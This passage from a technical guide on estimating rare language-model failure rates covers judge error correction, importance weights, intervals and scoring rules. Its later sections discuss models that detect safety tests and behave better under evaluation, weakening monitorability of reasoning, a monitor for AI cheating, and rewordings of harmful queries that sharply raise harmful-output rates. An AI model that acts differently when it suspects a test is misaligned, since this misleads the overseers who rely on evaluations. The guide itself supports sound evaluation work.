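| Rewriting endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Replies, and the ability to continue a partial one | Far rarer than 4.2 million ordinary replies could measure | Only for common scores |

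## Checking an estimate before relying on it

If a model fails once in a million runs, a tester usually can't run it enough times to check an estimate by counting failures. The tester can still look for signs that the estimate is wrong, first in the estimation method, then in the judge, the prompts and the model's behavior during tests.

### Starting with failures common enough to count

The tester should first use the method on failures common enough to count by plain sampling, for example at rates of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If the judge gives scores, the tester can make failures more common by lowering the cutoff.

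A steady trend in the errors is a bad sign even if each error is small. Suppose the estimates are 100%, 80% and 64% of the counted rates for failures that occur once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs. If the estimates keep losing a fifth with every tenfold drop in the rate, the estimate for a one-in-a-million failure will be 41% of the true rate. Detecting such a trend takes about 100 counted failures at each rate, so the one-in-10,000 failure requires about a million plain runs.

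A method that works on common failures may not work on rarer ones. Yang and colleagues tested the story-rewriting method of Dorman and colleagues on events with known probabilities. The method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the compute that Iterative Unalignment used.

Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS, their splitting method, on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, then applied it to tokens as rare as one in a billion. In a later check on 12 rare tokens with hexadecimal prompts, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low, although they had used hexadecimal prompts during development. The lowest rate at which a tester has compared estimates with counts is therefore an important part of the result, because any estimate below that rate is an extrapolation.

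### Inspecting the weights

For a weighted estimate, the tester should calculate the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², over the failures only, because including harmless replies can be misleading. For example, a proposal identical to the target model gives every reply a weight of 1, so its effective sample size over all replies equals the number of replies, but it finds no more failures than plain sampling.

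Suppose 1,000 replies from an altered copy include 50 failures. Of these, 49 have a weight of 0.001 and one has a weight of 0.05. The estimate is about one in 10,000, but the large weight supplies 51% of it, and the effective sample size is 3.8. A person should check that reply, since the estimate would fall by about half if the judge were wrong about it. If the reply is harmful, the tester should draw more samples rather than delete the reply or reduce its weight, which would make the estimate too low on average.

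A high effective sample size doesn't rule out the under-coverage described earlier, in which the proposal almost never produces one kind of failure. The formula uses only the weights of replies the tester has drawn, so a failure that never appears adds nothing to either sum, however large its weight would have been. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a proposal that favors one side of the failure region. Most batches miss the other side, so the weights look far more even than they are.

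Other diagnostics can also miss large errors. Parulekar and Liu examined how well GA-AMLS explored the activations at each stage. GA-AMLS accepted close to the intended 57% of proposed moves, even in runs that badly underestimated the probability. In the runs they examined in detail, scores about 9 to 13 moves apart were nearly unrelated, and each stage had 900 moves. Five repeated runs on the same token also gave nearly the same answer, and differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. Most of the error came from the distribution fitted to the activations, which every run shared.

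Comparing estimates from different proposals is more informative when the proposals are unlikely to miss the same failures. Two copies steered in the same direction at different strengths will probably miss the same ones, while a steered copy and a fine-tuned copy may not. If one proposal gives 6 ± 0.5 failures per 100,000 and the other gives 10 ± 1 (standard errors), the gap is about 3.6 standard errors of the difference and needs an explanation. The higher estimate is often closer to the truth, because a proposal that misses failures usually gives an estimate that is too low.

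The tester can also collect real failures from red-teaming, deployment logs or another proposal, and calculate the weight each would have had. This takes one pass through each model and no new sampling. If a reply's weight divided by the number of samples is larger than the estimate, drawing that reply once would have more than doubled the result. A few such replies are enough to show that the proposal covers the failures poorly.

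### Intervals when there are few failures

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small counts. With three failures in 100,000 runs, it goes from −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which Angell and colleagues use for their plain-sampling counts, goes from 0.6 to 8.8.

Weighted estimates often have no exact interval, so a common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the estimate. But it can reuse only the failures that the tester found. In the earlier example with a flag that catches 90% of failures, there is a 27% chance that the 129,000 runs on unflagged prompts produce none. If the 39,000 runs on flagged prompts then produce 350 failures, the estimate is 9.0 per 100,000 and the bootstrap interval is about 8.0 to 9.9, which excludes the true rate of 10. By the rule of three,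 the unflagged prompts could add as much as 2.3 per 100,000, and the tester should report this figure alongside the interval.

An estimate of zero means only that the method found no failures. The two prompt-search methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark often gave zero for tokens that appeared in the four billion reference runs. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of zero that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one rewording, the estimate was 14%.

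If n weighted samples contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3M/n on the target model's failure rate, where M is a cap on the weight of any harmful reply. The factor of M is needed because the proposal may fail as little as 1/M times as often as the target model. Drawing a tenth of complete replies from the target model caps the weights at 10, so 1,000 weighted replies without a failure give a limit of 3%, the same as 100 plain runs without a failure. Observing no failures doesn't give a useful limit if the weights have no useful cap.

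### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

None of these intervals covers errors by the judge. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmful, and let s be its recall, the share of harmful replies that it catches. The measured failure rate is

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the true rate p is one in 10,000, the judge catches every harmful reply, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless replies, where f is one in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, eleven times the true rate. About ten of every eleven flagged replies are harmless, even though the judge is right 99.9% of the time.

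When p is small, false positives distort the estimate much more than missed harms do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest selects a daily sample using risk scores, labels it with a language model, and reweights the results. If the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, the measured rate is nearly double the true one, whereas a recall of 90% lowers the estimate by only 10%. Pinterest therefore writes the language model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

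Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which statisticians have used since 1978:

p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

Dobi and colleagues apply this correction when f is more than about a tenth of the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyzes the same correction for language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which examples people should label to narrow the interval.

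For rare failures, the judge's false positive rate, f, is hard to measure accurately enough. Suppose people label 10,000 replies as harmless, and the judge wrongly flagged ten of them. The 95% interval for f is then about 5 to 18 per 10,000. If the measured failure rate is 11 per 10,000 and the true rate is 1 per 10,000, subtracting f gives an estimate anywhere from −7 to 6 per 10,000. Measuring f to within a tenth of the true failure rate would take about ten million labeled replies.

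Checking the flagged replies by hand is much more efficient. In the example above, a million runs produce about 1,100 flags. Reviewers who read all of them will find the 100 real failures, which gives a relative error of 10% without needing to know f. If they read a random 200 instead, they will find about 18 real failures, and the relative error rises to about 22%. When the replies have unequal weights, reviewers should check those with the largest weights first. Dobi and colleagues send the positives that most influence the estimate to experts whenever the measured rate changes unexpectedly. The experts usually find that false positives are borderline content, so testers also need a written rule for borderline cases.

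Checking the flagged replies by hand doesn't recover the harms the judge missed. If the judge's recall is 80%, the checked count is 20% too low, and the tester has to divide it by 0.8. Measuring recall directly is difficult because only about one in 50,000 unflagged replies is a missed harm. Someone who read 3,000 of them would have a 94% chance of finding none.

Recall can be far below 80%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the recall of judges for agents that carry out transactions over several turns. If a judge with that recall flagged 10% of cases, and every flag were correct, 29% to 56% of cases would be defective. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to scale up.

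One check is to run the judge on known failures. AISI did this with a monitor for cheating by AI models, using cases people had identified by hand. Because the monitor could still miss some cheating, AISI reported its results as lower bounds. The known failures need to resemble those the tester is trying to count, since a judge may catch open compliance but miss subtle sabotage. Dobi and colleagues estimate their judge's error rates on a random subset of the same weighted sample, because a judge may make more mistakes on risky content than on a convenient set of examples.

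*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, separates violations that software can verify from those that depend on a judge. It reports the verified rate as a lower bound and the uncorrected total as the main result, and uses the corrected rate only to estimate how much judge errors could matter. For failures as rare as one in 10,000, the uncorrected total would be a poor main result, but the verified count would still be useful.

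### Rewording the prompts

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different version of that prompt. The table gives Angell and colleagues' estimates for two of the harmful queries that Grok-3 reworded, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Query | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
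|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5 in 1 trillion | 0.15% |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

For Phi-4, asking for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender" raised the estimated probability of a harmful output by a factor of 300 million, which is more than any plausible sampling error in the original estimate. The same rewording of the xenophobia query was the worst for both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, though not for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that one model can sometimes help find dangerous wordings for another.

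The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, because an estimate with a large upward error is more likely to rank first. A tester should therefore estimate the highest-scoring rewording again with fresh samples. As described earlier, plain runs confirmed that many of the highest-scoring rewordings caused frequent failures.

A tester who wants the overall failure rate p needs to know how often users choose each wording, since a few bad wordings can account for most of the failures. Varying the mix of topics and wordings within a plausible range shows roughly how much p depends on it. The interval should also reflect the number of separate queries. Angell and colleagues' 7,725 rewordings come from only 309 queries, so a bootstrap should resample whole queries along with all their rewordings, as *ScopeBench* does with tasks.

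### Whether the model behaves the same outside tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with real users, in which case the estimate is accurate only for tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently, so this finding doesn't show how wrong an estimate would be. As an extreme case, suppose a model fails once in 10,000 runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never fails when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs and never in deployment, the tester will measure one failure in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the deployment rate.

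Control variates, importance sampling and the other methods in earlier sections can't correct this error, because they only reduce noise in the target model's estimated failure rate under test conditions. Using a correlated model that doesn't detect tests can't correct it either, because the paired runs still measure the target model's behavior in a test.

The best check is to compare test and deployment results for failures common enough to count in both, as OpenAI did with its simulated conversations. Before release, a tester can compare the model's behavior on artificial test cases and on more realistic versions of the same tasks. AIAIAI.FYI advises making tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that a task is a test. A tester can also compare failure rates in runs with and without a mention of testing in the model's output. However, the two groups of runs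 may differ in other ways, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Reading the model's reasoning may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that let a monitor catch bad behavior are weakening in frontier models, some faster than they had expected. The recall of a judge that relies on written reasoning could therefore fall from one model to the next, and the tester would have to measure it again.

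### Scoring competing estimators

When the true probabilities are known, researchers can compare several methods on the same events. The ranking depends on how the researchers score errors. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the estimate.

- **Relative squared error** is (p̂/p − 1)².
- **Squared log error** is (log₁₀(p̂/p))².
- **Itakura–Saito loss** is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.
- **Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss**, which Parulekar and Liu introduced, is p^(α−2) times the integral of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) from t = p to t = p̂.

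In the SPB loss, α controls the penalty for underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high, and larger values penalize underestimates more. Setting α to 2 and ε to zero gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. An optional setting, γ, gives more weight to the rarest events.

| Estimate | Relative squared error | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito | SPB with α = 1.5 |
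|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 4 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 4 | 94 | 16 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Finite |

Relative squared error is a poor choice for safety work because a method that always gives zero scores better (1) than one whose estimates are always three times too high (4). Yang and colleagues add that a few enormous overestimates can account for most of a method's average relative squared error. If those overestimates don't occur in a limited number of runs, a very unstable method will look accurate.

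Squared log error penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, but it can favor a forecast that is too low. Suppose a tester thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. The average is about 0.5%, but reporting 0.1% gives the lowest expected squared log error. The Itakura–Saito loss is lowest on average when the tester reports 0.5%. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The SPB loss is also proper without its scaling factor, p^(α−2). With that factor and α = 1.5, reporting 0.1% again gives the lowest average loss in this example.

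Yang and colleagues instead use the quantile log error. They repeat an estimate many times, calculate the size of each error in powers of ten, and take the 95th percentile. A value of 1 is the factor-of-ten standard described earlier. The score doesn't depend on how large the worst 5% of errors are, so rare extreme errors can't distort it, but it can't be used to measure them either. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that gives zero more than 5% of the time fails every accuracy standard.

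Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of recorded activations. Their results show how much the choice of method matters. The table gives the average SPB loss over eight prompt distributions. Lower is better, and scores can be compared only at the same value of α.

| Target model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
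|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 860 | 4,500 |

The ranking reverses when the loss function penalizes underestimates more heavily. QLD's overestimates, which are largest for the rarest tokens, then add relatively little to its loss, while GA-AMLS's errors are more evenly balanced but include some severe underestimates. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, an estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of 992, compared with 5.9 for one 1,000 times too high, so a few severe underestimates can determine the result. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal prompts account for 93% of the total GA-AMLS loss at α = 2.

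The uncertainty in the reference values also affects the comparison. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times in the reference runs, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long per estimate, which none of these scores reflects.

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and values of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. Researchers should choose α before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick a value that favors either method. A method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper limit, because it could still underestimate the probability of the next failure. For a deployment decision, an accurate estimate with an interval that reflects its uncertainty is more useful than an estimate with an unknown upward bias.

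### What testers should report

Someone who relies on the estimate will need the following information from the tester:

- the quantity estimated (the failure rate, the probability for one prompt or the worst of many), with the prompt distribution and sampling settings
- the cheap model or proposal, how the tester made it, and the total compute, including training and judging
- the number of actual failures found, including how many came from prompts or replies that the cheap model rated as safe
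- the interval, how the tester calculated it, and an upper limit for any group with no failures
- the effective sample size among failures, the largest weight's share of the estimate, and the results from other proposals
- the judge's false-positive rate and recall, the number of human labels behind each, and how many flagged replies people checked
- the lowest failure rate at which the tester compared the method with a direct count
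- the range of estimates across rewordings, and any evidence that the model behaves differently in tests
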